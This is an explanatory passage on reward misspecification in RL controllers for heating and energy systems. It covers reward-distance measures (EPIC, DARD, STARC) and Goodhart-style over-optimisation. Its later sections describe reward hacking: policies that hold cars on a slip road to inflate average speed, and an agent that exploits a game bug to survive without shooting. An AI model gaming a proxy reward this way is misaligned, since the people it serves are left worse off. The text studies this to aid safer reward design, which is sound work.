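Experiments on heating and cooling usually vary the weight on comfort. In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024) used Sinergym, a framework for training controllers on detailed building simulations. They trained agents for an office building and a data centre in three climates, with comfort weights of 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent and a single training seed. Discomfort fell most when the weight rose from 25 to 50 per cent. In the office in a cool climate, that change hardly increased power use, so a designer who chose the lower weight would have saved the occupants very little power.

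In two cases, an agent with a comfort weight of 100 per cent did slightly worse on comfort than one with 75 per cent. The team also tried weights of 95, 97 and 99 per cent for the office and found only tiny differences. This suggests that the agents had reached the limit of the comfort they could provide, and that a resident who asked for more would not get it.

Before applying the percentage weights, the reward multiplies power and temperature deviation by two scaling constants, which the team chose empirically. The meaning of "half comfort, half energy" depends on those constants, so a resident could not state a preference with the percentages alone.

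Designers also differ over how to define comfort. Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *PIRS*, compared four rewards for controlling five simulated homes in CityLearn. One counts only energy. The other three add a price term and a comfort term, which is based on how far the indoor temperature is from 21 °C, how far it is from a band around the thermostat setting, or the predicted mean vote (PMV). PMV is a standard index that uses air temperature, radiant temperature, air speed, humidity, activity and clothing to estimate how warm or cold people feel. The table gives averages over five seeds, relative to a rule-based controller whose value is set to 1. Ramping measures how sharply the homes' combined load changes from hour to hour.

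| Reward used in training | Electricity use | Ramping | Daily peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy only | 1.20 | 2.36 | 1.46 |
| With distance from 21 °C | 1.24 | 2.47 | 1.49 |
| With distance from setpoint band | 1.03 | 1.55 | 0.96 |
| With PMV | 1.08 | 1.78 | 1.06 |

The energy-only agents did poorly on ramping and peaks, which matter to a grid operator who wants a smooth load, but the choice of reward can't explain these results. The agents also used more electricity than the setpoint and PMV agents, even though their reward was based only on saving electricity, so they can't have found the best policy for it. The likely reason is short training. Each agent trained for 50,000 hourly steps, or under six simulated years, while the learners in the Brussels heat pump study trained for 1.2 million quarter-hours.

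A deeper problem with the comparison of comfort definitions is that this version of CityLearn does not provide indoor temperatures, so Zaregarizi and Yavari used the outdoor temperature in every comfort term. The controller can't change the outdoor temperature, so the comfort term is the same whatever it does and can't affect which policy is best. Because the setpoint and PMV rewards have identical weights, they have in effect the same best policy, and the difference in ramping between them (1.55 against 1.78) must come from training. The study reports no comfort results, and it could not have measured comfort properly without indoor temperatures.

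There is no standard reward in the literature. Nearly every study in the review by Togashi (2025), which Liebeskind and colleagues cite, had its own reward. Zaregarizi and Yavari also cite Togashi for the point that most of these formulas are specific to one problem and rarely carry over to other buildings or climates. Researchers outside heating and cooling also tune their own rewards. Papadopoulos and colleagues set their weights by "manual reward shaping", and Yao and colleagues ranked their aims by importance, then set the weights by trial and error. Such tuning finds weights under which training works and the results look reasonable to the engineer, but it doesn't show what the customer would choose.

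### When the simulator is to blame

A policy can disappoint its user even when the reward is right, because designers usually train it in a simulator that differs from the real system. Let J be the user's return in the real system and π the policy that the designer installs. As before, π_u and π_d are the best policies for the user's and the designer's rewards, here in the real system. The user's regret splits into two parts:

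J(π_u) − J(π) = [J(π_u) − J(π_d)] + [J(π_d) − J(π)]

The first bracket is the loss from misspecification. The second is the loss from anything that stopped the designer from finding π_d, such as an inaccurate simulator, too little training or missing sensors. The second bracket can be negative if the error happens to suit the user. A better reward reduces only the first loss, while a better simulator reduces only the second.

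One can tell them apart by scoring the installed policy on the designer's reward in the real system. If another available policy scores higher, the installed policy isn't π_d, and at least part of the problem has a cause other than the choice of reward.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller at a research factory in Darmstadt. It runs a gas boiler, a heat store and two units that generate both heat and electricity. Its reward combines operating costs with penalties for missing the target temperature and for switching equipment on too often. In 90 days of simulation, the learned controller's total reward was −1,345, better than the −1,839 of the factory's rule-based controller. In three days at the real plant, its total was −297, worse than the rule-based controller's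 −95. The reward was the same throughout, so misspecification can't explain the reversal.

Most of the loss in performance came from the supply temperature. The learned policy fell short by an average of 0.9 degrees in simulation and 3.5 degrees in the plant, while the rules fell short by 1.1 degrees in both. The engineers had calibrated the simulator with measurements from the plant, and over a two-day check its totals for electricity and gas were within 6 per cent of the real ones. But several calibrated values ended up at the edge of their permitted range, a sign that something in the model or the measurements was still wrong. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test lasted only three days and the two controllers started with the plant in different states.

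The team also measured carbon emissions, which were not part of the reward. The learned policy emitted 9 per cent less carbon dioxide per kWh than the rules in simulation and 1.4 per cent less in the real plant. An owner who cared only about carbon would have preferred the learned policy in both settings, even though it did much worse in the plant on the reward it was trained for.

Missing information can hurt performance similarly, even when the objective stays the same. Sacilotto and colleagues tested an MPC controller that had to set the battery's power before measuring demand and solar output for the coming quarter-hour. It did worse than the simple solar-storage rule in 17 of 20 cases. When MPC had the current measurement, with the same objective, model and forecasts, it beat the rule in most cases where the objective was cost or marginal emissions.

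### The table that is usually missing

A full comparison would be a table with a row for each training reward and a column for each user's objective. In every column, the policy trained for that user should score best. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong in training, as with the energy-only agents in CityLearn. The gap between any other entry and the best one is an estimate of the user's regret. The table would also show which mismatches between reward and objective cause large regret, and whether some policy performs tolerably for every user.

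Manjavacas and colleagues compared office agents in the climates where they had trained and in other climates. In the cool climate, the agent trained there scored −0.226 and the agent trained in the hot climate scored −0.258. In the hot climate, the local agent scored −0.454 and the one from the cool climate scored −0.482. The local agent outscored the other learned agents in each of the three climates, but a simple rule-based controller beat it in all three, a weakness that a comparison among learned agents alone would have hidden.

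Tables that show how controllers trained on different objectives score on different user objectives are much harder to find, and none of the energy studies above includes one. Papadopoulos and colleagues provide a single column of such a table, with two training rewards scored on one objective. Researchers could often fill in the rest without further training if they recorded each policy's total for every term, including terms that its reward leaves out.

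Yao and colleagues come closest to scoring controllers on objectives they were not trained for. They report yearly money and carbon savings, peak load, and battery wear for seven sets of weights. Three of the sets differ only in the carbon weight. As it rises from 0.125 to 0.25 to 0.5, the carbon saved grows from 5.3 to 6.7 to 8.2 tonnes, and the money saved falls from $66,780 to $65,990 to $64,410. Assigning a dollar value to each tonne gives a small table of each policy's yearly loss in dollars, compared with the best of the three policies for each user. The values of $750 and $2,000 per tonne are illustrative.

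| Carbon weight in training | User who values only money | User who values a tonne at $750 | User who values a tonne at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0 | 280 | 3,440 |
| 0.25 | 790 | 0 | 1,380 |
| 0.5 | 2,370 | 470 | 0 |

The middle weight is never the worst choice, and its largest loss is $1,380, compared with $3,440 and $2,370 for the other two. A designer who knew nothing about the customer might reasonably pick it. The losses are small next to total savings of about $65,000. Their reliability is hard to judge because Yao and colleagues give one result per setting, with no spread across seeds, and tested the controllers on the same year of data they had trained them on.

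The table also leaves out battery wear and peak load. A fourth controller, with a carbon weight of 0.25 and half the usual penalty for battery wear, saved $68,140, more than any of the three. A user who looked only at the electricity bill would choose it, but it wore the battery 16 per cent more than the controller with the lowest carbon weight. Whether the extra $1,360 a year is worth it depends on the price of a new battery.

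## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Filling in a table of training rewards and user objectives requires training a policy for every row. Comparing the reward functions directly would take less computation, and a designer could use the comparison to spot problems before training starts. It would also separate faults in the reward from faults in training.

### Why subtraction misleads

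In this example, a house is either cold or warm. If the controller heats during a step, the house ends that step warm. If it leaves the heating off, the house ends the step cold. The user's reward subtracts one point for heating and three for ending a step cold. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to heat at every step. The table compares this reward with three others.

| Step | User's reward | Times ten | Shaped | Penalties swapped |
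|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, heats, ends warm | −1 | −10 | 8 | −3 |
| Cold, off, ends cold | −3 | −30 | −3 | −1 |
| Warm, heats, ends warm | −1 | −10 | −2 | −3 |
| Warm, off, ends cold | −3 | −30 | −13 | −1 |
| Largest difference from user's reward | 0 | 27 | 10 | 2 |

The shaped reward adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the user's reward. Φ is called a potential, and here it is ten for warm and zero for cold. Engineers use shaping to speed up learning, because it immediately rewards the controller for progress that would otherwise be rewarded later. Shaping can't change which policy is best, because each state's potential is added when the controller arrives there and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no policy can affect that.

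Swapping the two penalties does change the best policy, which now never heats. A user who starts in the cold house then gets a return of −30 instead of −10, the worst possible. Yet when distance is measured by subtracting one reward from the other, this reward is the closest of the three to the user's. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *STARC* that two rewards can be arbitrarily far apart and still rank all policies identically, or arbitrarily close and rank them in opposite orders.

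### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduces a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which ignores both scale and shaping. The first step converts each reward R for going from state s to state s′ by action a into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently, and E is the average over them. Shaping lowers the average reward for leaving s by Φ(s), so subtracting that average adds Φ(s) back. The average for leaving s′ cancels the shaping term for s′ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

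In the two-state house, with every state and action equally likely, the user's reward and the shaped reward both become +1 for heating and −1 for staying off. The reward multiplied by ten becomes +10 and −10, and the swapped reward becomes −1 and +1.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of steps, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance ranges from zero for perfect correlation to one for perfect opposition, and the scale of the rewards doesn't affect it. If the coverage distribution consists of the four steps in the table, the EPIC distance is zero for the first two alternatives and one for the swapped penalties.

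EPIC also limits the user's regret from the designer's best policy:

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the user's reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

K depends on the coverage. For every transition, K times its share of the sample must be at least the probability that either best policy makes that transition at any given time. For example, if one of these policies has a 20 per cent chance of making a transition at some moment, and that transition makes up 0.1 per cent of the sample, K must be at least 200. If the sample leaves the transition out, no K is large enough and the guarantee does not hold.

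The bound is loose. Even in the two-state house, where K is 4 with equal coverage of the four possible steps, the bound rules out nothing unless the distance is about 0.01 or less.

The distances are more useful for ranking rewards. In one experiment, a simulated point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. A reward learned from labelled examples had an EPIC distance of 0.036 from the true one, and policies trained on it scored −5.5, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. A reward inferred from expert behaviour had a distance of 0.57, and policies trained on it scored −27. The ranking also held in a second maze, where the wall had been moved and policies trained in the first maze ran into it. Testing a trained policy in the first maze would not have shown which reward would still work in the second.

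### DARD: leave out impossible steps

EPIC's averages pair every state with every other, so they include a step in which the two-state house heats and still ends cold. This does little harm when the reward is a written formula, which gives the step a sensible value of −4. But a neural network that learned its reward from data may return almost anything for a step unlike those it trained on. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a step in which a home robot teleports across a room.

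Their dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD) draws next states from a model of the system instead, and keeps EPIC's correlation step. They tested both distances in a simulation where the controller steers around bouncing balls. One learned reward had an EPIC distance of 0.69 from the true reward, which suggests the two were almost unrelated. But its DARD distance was only 0.03, and policies trained on it scored at least as well as policies trained on the true reward. With a simulated robot arm, the EPIC distance was slightly smaller for a reward learned from preferences than for one learned from labels, although policies trained on the first scored 33 and policies trained on the second scored 82. The DARD distance was smaller for the reward learned from labels.

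DARD assumes that the system will behave the same way after installation, whereas EPIC allows for a changed environment. DARD also has no proven regret bound. Wulfe and colleagues found that it works badly when neighbouring steps earn almost identical rewards, because noise then dominates the comparison. Floor heating may be such a case, because fifteen minutes of heating hardly changes the room temperature, so the comfort term is nearly the same whatever the controller does.

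### STARC: bounds in both directions

A term that the controller can't influence can badly distort the EPIC distance. Suppose the user's reward and the swapped one both gain ten points when a step ends in mild weather and lose ten when it ends in freezing weather, with each equally common. The swapped reward still leads to the user's worst policy, but the shared weather term now dominates the correlation, and the EPIC distance falls from 1 to 0.1. Such terms occur in practice. For example, the CityLearn comparison of comfort definitions had outdoor temperature in every comfort term.

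EPIC's bound on the user's loss scales with the size of the reward, including parts no policy can change. Skalse and colleagues instead measure the loss as a share of the gap between the user's best and worst possible returns. They prove that EPIC puts no fixed limit on that share.

Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison). One version starts by choosing any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and finding V(s), the return that policy expects from each state. It then replaces the reward for action a in state s with:

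E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is now the state that really follows. This is how much better or worse the action is than the fixed policy's average. Weather affects both equally, so it drops out, and the user's reward in the two-state house becomes +1 and −1 again. The same step removes another harmless change, in which a reward pays more for one possible next state and less for another but the average stays the same. The method then divides each reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

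The upper bound covers any two policies π₁ and π₂ for which the designer's reward rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. If the designer replaces π₁ with π₂, the user's loss satisfies:

J_u(π₁) − J_u(π₂) ≤ U × (best J_u − worst J_u) × distance

U is a constant that depends on the system but not on the two rewards. The lower bound replaces ≤ with ≥ and U with another constant, L, and it holds for at least one such pair of policies. A small distance therefore guarantees that every change the designer's reward favours is nearly harmless to the user. If the distance is large, at least one such change is harmful, but training may not make that change, so a large distance doesn't prove that the designer's best policy is bad for the user.

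*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* points out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. If actions don't affect what happens, all policies earn the same reward, so regret is zero however much the reward functions differ. STARC avoids this problem because its calculation uses the dynamics of one particular environment.

Any STARC distance is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between the two rewards after removing everything that doesn't affect how they rank policies. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a small angle makes further optimisation of the designer's reward less likely to start lowering the user's reward.

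Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, where they could calculate the regret exactly. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the STARC version above. In a continuous robot-arm simulation, where they had to estimate the distance from samples, the estimates ranked the rewards in the expected order but were far from the correct values. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, which should have been zero, and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. A designer could use such estimates to rank candidates but shouldn't treat a single figure as a measure of safety.

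STARC also takes more computation. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that estimating V can take about as much work as learning a policy, which a direct comparison was supposed to avoid. They also show that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when the data cover few of the possible transitions. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but a controller that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their own distance adds further averages to EPIC's first step to handle the missing transitions.

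### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

All three distances require the user's objective as a formula, which few residents could supply. It is easier for a resident to look at records of several days and say which went better. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measures how far a reward agrees with such a ranking. A trajectory is a record of states and actions over time, and the reward ranks trajectories by their returns. With P pairs in the same order as the person's and Q in the opposite order, and no ties, the coefficient is:

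(P − Q) / (P + Q)

Pairs that are tied in only one of the two rankings increase the denominator. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and shaping doesn't affect it if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states.

In one example, a driving reward gives 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would choose the parked car. These four options form six pairs, and the reward ranks the other five as most people would. The coefficient is therefore fairly high, at (5 − 1)/6 or 0.67, even though the one disagreement is over whether to accept a 10 per cent chance of a crash. Because the coefficient counts every pair equally, however much is at stake, it can't put a limit on regret.

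Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps engineers choose between reward functions. Eleven RL practitioners saw pairs of reward functions for a simple grid game about finding food and water, along with a simulated expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Shown only the formulas, they picked the reward that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They picked it 93 per cent of the time with the coefficient, and 95 per cent when a plot of the two rankings was added. The expert's ranking came from the game's own score, so it had none of the inconsistency of a real person's ranking.

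A follow-up used a person's judgements and a harder task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. The practitioners were guided by one author's preferences between 15 pairs of video clips. Policies trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time for the six people who saw the coefficient and 20 per cent for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The other five could already see which clip in each pair their weights favoured, which is the information the coefficient summarises. People who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

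Two even simpler measures use plain correlation. The first correlates the two rewards step by step without standardising them. For the user's reward and its shaped copy in the two-state house, this gives a Pearson distance of 0.36 instead of zero. The second correlates the returns of whole episodes, which removes the shaping only if all the episodes start in the same state or in states with the same potential. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* reports that, in a simulation of a point moving along a line from random starting positions, this second measure gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

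### A rare state that training will find

The maze experiment includes a reward designed to defeat these measures. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a "mirage" on the far side of the wall, where it assigns a higher value than it does at the goal. Policies trained on it head for the mirage and score −30.4. A reward learned from preferences is slightly wrong in many places, but policies trained on it score −5.6. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward for three kinds of sampled behaviour.

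| Behaviour sampled | EPIC, learned reward | EPIC, mirage | Return correlation, learned reward | Return correlation, mirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.069 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| Expert policy | 0.100 | 0.00005 | 0.360 | below 0.00001 |
| Mixture of both | 0.057 | 0.397 | 0.020 | 0.166 |

When EPIC is computed from random or expert behaviour alone, it rates the disastrous reward as the better of the two. Random movement rarely gets past the wall, and the expert has no reason to go near the mirage. A mixture of random and expert behaviour gets round the wall and then strays to the mirage. This reverses the ranking, but choosing that mixture required some idea of where to look.

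DARD probably depends even more on the sample, because it uses only steps close to those in the data. The alignment coefficient can't detect the mirage unless one of the ranked trajectories passes through it. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards, which makes it more likely that one will. An exact STARC calculation includes every reachable state, so its guarantee covers the mirage. But in a system with many thousands of states, a single state may add very little to the distance. U must then be very large for the bound to hold, so a small distance could still allow a serious loss.

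Training a policy on the designer's reward is a better test here, because training pushes the policy towards the behaviour with the highest reward. The test still covers only the behaviour which that particular training run can reach.

### Different rewards with the same best policy

Conversely, two rewards can be far apart even when regret is zero. In the earlier example, three actions earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) points on two terms. A user who gives the first term a weight of 0.9 and a designer who gives it 0.51 both prefer the first action, so regret is zero. But the EPIC distance between their rewards, with equal coverage of the actions, is 0.58, and the alignment coefficient for the three actions is only 0.33. STARC distances are also well above zero, because the two rewards rank the other two actions in opposite orders.

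Lowering the designer's weight to 0.49 cuts this user's return by almost nine-tenths but raises the EPIC distance only from 0.58 to 0.66. Because the distance changes smoothly with the weights, it can't show where the best policy switches.

The disagreement between the rewards at 0.9 and 0.51 still matters. If a fault rules out the first action, the designer's policy falls back on the second, which earns this user 0.3, although the third would earn 1. The distances are large because they compare how the rewards rank all options, including those the best policy never uses.

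Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition for two rewards, R₁ and R₂, to have the same best policies. There must be a function ψ that assigns each state a number such that, for every action, the expected value of R₂ + γψ(next state) is at most ψ(current state), with equality exactly when the action is best under R₁. Checking this condition requires knowing which actions are best under R₁, so it still requires solving the control problem.

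### Choosing a measure

EPIC works well for an early check of rewards written as formulas, particularly for a controller that will be used in many different buildings. DARD is safer when one of the rewards is a neural network and a good model of the system exists. STARC is the right choice for checking that two rewards rank every policy in one known system the same way, if the designer has the computing resources to calculate it. If nobody can write down the user's objective, the alignment coefficient is the only one of these measures that applies, and its value depends on which trajectories the person sees.

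*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient instead of trained policies, partly because training is expensive and partly because the coefficient reflects the ranking of all trajectories, not just the top ones. That is reasonable for judging the reward itself, but the top of the ranking matters most to someone about to install the controller, because training steers the controller toward those trajectories.

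Even a distance of zero does not guarantee a good controller. Each of these distances would have been smallest with the Brussels MPC controller set to the user's own weight of 0.07, but that user did better with it set to 2. To find out how many extra kilowatt-hours or degree-hours a mismatch will cause, a designer has to build the controller, run it in conditions like those of the real house, and score it on the user's objective.

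## When better optimisation makes the user worse off

The CityLearn agents trained only to save electricity did badly even on their own reward, so longer training would probably have helped their users too. But better optimisation can also make users worse off. In 2022, Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of very different sizes on nine faulty rewards. Under five of the rewards, larger networks served the user worse than smaller ones.

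### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

The traffic simulator mixes a few automated cars with others that follow a standard model of human driving. In one layout, cars join a highway from a slip road. In another, the highway narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. The policy sets the acceleration of the automated cars and observes only those cars and their immediate neighbours.

The epidemic simulator uses data from Austin, Texas. Each day the policy receives test results and can raise, lower or keep the current stage of restrictions, out of five. The glucose simulator, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, models a person with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes the policy sets an insulin dose based on the past four hours of doses and noisy glucose readings. The fourth simulator is the video game *Riverraid*, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

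The team trained networks of many sizes on each designer's reward and scored the resulting policies on the user's objective. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator.

| Simulator | Fault in the designer's reward | Did larger networks hurt the user? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | – |
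| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | – |
| Epidemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| *Riverraid* | A penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

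In the four abrupt cases, small networks behaved acceptably but networks above a certain size switched to a different strategy, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning.

The team also strengthened the optimisation in ways other than enlarging the network. When they let the policy in the traffic experiment choose accelerations in finer steps, the designer's reward stayed about the same while the user's objective fell. More virus testing in the epidemic simulator had a similar but smaller effect.

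A "no" in the table therefore doesn't rule out harm. When the specified objective in *Riverraid* gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first improved performance on the user's objective and then worsened it.

### A blocked slip road and an early lockdown

In the merging layout, the user wants a short commute and the designer rewards high average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars, one of them an automated car on the slip road. If it merges, every car slows to 18 metres per second. If it stops before the merge, the other 19 cars continue at 20 and the average is 19, so the designer's reward is higher even though the automated car never arrives.

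These numbers are made up, but the larger networks did find the strategy of holding the automated cars on the slip road, and average commute time rose sharply. The smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the highway a little.

The epidemic case is less clear-cut. The designer's reward combines infections with the severity of restrictions, and the user's objective adds the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed much sign of trouble, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this policy as a failure because strict rules without a visible emergency may cause public unrest. A health official might well prefer it, since it did better on both outcomes the designer chose to measure.

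Sometimes a faulty reward leads to the right behaviour. In *Riverraid*, the team rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but the user wanted a high game score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, so they collected points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level, where it could survive without shooting.

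### Whether health or cost is the true objective

In the glucose simulator, the designer's reward penalises health risk, while the patient wants the cheapest treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, and found that the larger network's treatment cost more overall.

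At those prices, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units of insulin, so the safer treatment costs more only if it uses more than that many extra units for each visit it prevents. If insulin were cheap enough, the safer treatment would also be cheaper, and the conflict would disappear without any change to the controller.

Later studies reversed the roles, treating health as the true objective and cost as the designer's faulty substitute (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024, *Correlated Proxies*; Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*). In *Correlated Proxies*, a policy trained only to save money scored about eight times worse on health risk than the existing policy used for comparison.

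All three papers use the same simulator, and none contains a mistake. Researchers can use the simulator to measure how much a patient who can't afford insulin and a doctor who wants to prevent emergencies would each lose under the other's policy, but they have to decide whose loss counts as the failure.

### Why a positive correlation offers little protection

Pan and colleagues found that users could end up worse off even when the designer's reward was positively correlated with the user's. They took one version of each policy from the first 1 per cent of training and another from when the designer's reward peaked, then ran each version 30 times and correlated the two rewards. The correlation was usually positive, and it was lower after training but still high. The only negative correlation was between average speed and commute time in the merging layout, which also showed some of the worst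 hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues sampled automated cars that drove like people and found that higher speeds went with shorter commutes. Training then changes how the cars drive, so the correlation may no longer hold.

A heat pump controller can leave the user much worse off even when the designer's and user's rewards are highly correlated. Suppose the designer's weight on discomfort is 0.02, the user's is 2, and an ordinary thermostat is running the house. Energy use varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 1 point. The thermostat works well, so discomfort has a standard deviation of only 0.1 degree-hours, and it varies independently of energy. The correlation between the two rewards is then 0.98, because almost all the variation in both comes from energy. But in the Brussels house, the controller set to 0.02 left the heating off, which gave a user with a weight of 2 a penalty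 41 times the lowest available. A thermostat that kept the room more comfortable would bring the correlation even closer to one, while making it less informative about what would happen in a cold house.

### When two rewards can never disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a substitute reward is safe whatever path the training takes. They call two rewards hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their test for safety is therefore much stricter than one that only rules out leaving the user worse off than under an acceptable base policy.

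"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks a worse result above a better one, although it sometimes ranks two results as equal when the owner would not. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

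The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so it has only eight options. Most controllers can change their behaviour by tiny amounts, and then unhackable rewards all but vanish. The argument runs as follows:

1. Describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which is a point in a space with one coordinate for every state and action.
2. A return is a weighted sum of those coordinates, so each reward corresponds to a direction in which the return rises fastest.
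3. If two rewards have different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other.
4. If the policy can change slightly in every possible way, that step leads to another available policy, and the two rewards disagree about whether it is an improvement.

The only exceptions are pairs of rewards that rank all policies in the same order and rewards that give every policy the same value. Skalse and colleagues prove that the result also holds among policies that are nearly optimal for the designer, and among policies that hardly ever act at random.

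For a heat pump, this makes any difference between the designer's and user's weights hackable. Suppose the designer gives each degree-hour of discomfort a weight of 0.3 and the user gives it 0.4. A change that saves 0.35 points of energy for each extra degree-hour is then a gain by the designer's weight and a very small loss by the user's.

With a finite list of policies, there is always some reward that is unhackable without being a copy of the user's objective. For example, suppose a manufacturer can choose only among the three Brussels controllers compared earlier. Under both the 0.07 and 2 weights, the MPC controller set to 2 ranks first, the standard controller second and never heating third. A manufacturer who used one of these weights when the user's was the other would still choose the best of the three controllers for the user.

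Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts policies that training would almost certainly never find, and a hackable reward may never cause harm in practice.

### What happens to a term the designer left out

A stronger prediction comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They model a world with several attributes, such as comfort or quiet, and start from four premises:

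- The user always prefers more of each attribute.
- The designer's reward includes only some of the attributes.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls.
- The system keeps optimising until the designer's reward is as high as it can go.

If the system settles into a stable state, every attribute the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little more to raise an attribute that the reward includes.

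An omitted attribute's lowest value may still be tolerable to the user. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the user's loss can grow without limit under two further conditions. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and extreme trade-offs between attributes must eventually be bad for the user. The second condition typically holds when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less to the user than the last or uses up more resources.

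In one example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of their values can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 for each, or 20 in total. If the reward includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, those two end at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of about 14. In the simulations, optimising any two of the four attributes eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

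The paper also derives two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. The other is to let the person revise the reward regularly so that it always covers what currently matters most. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person can react. Combining the two remedies produces the best possible outcome for the person.

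### Stopping before the user's return falls

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* tests how often this happens in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees. It pairs a true reward with substitutes at various distances from it, then optimises each substitute with increasing strength. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell.

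Geometry explains why better optimisation can make the user worse off. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside this solid and moves in the direction of the designer's reward. Both returns rise if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the user's reward. When training reaches a face, it can't go straight on, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the designer's return but may lower the user's. Each further face turns the path again, and the designer gains less and less for the same change in behaviour.

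This leads to a rule for stopping early. If the designer knows that their reward and the user's are at most an angle θ apart, training should stop when the gain in the designer's return, per unit of change in the occupancy measure, falls below sin θ times the steepest gain possible. For θ = 30 degrees, that is half the steepest gain. Training further would start to lower the return under at least one reward within θ of the designer's, and that reward might be the user's.

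The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. That is a large loss when about four-fifths of the experiments had no fall to prevent. The rule also gives no protection if the designer underestimates the angle.

### Which premises fail in ordinary energy control

The prediction of unlimited loss depends on premises that mostly don't hold for a heat pump. Comfort can improve only up to a point, because a room inside the comfort band has no discomfort left to remove. In Brussels, raising an already high weight on discomfort increased energy use only slightly. A controller optimised only for comfort would probably waste some electricity, but it would gain nothing by further heating a room that was already warm enough.

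A controller rewarded only for saving energy drives comfort to its minimum, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict. The result is an unheated house, which is a severe but limited loss.

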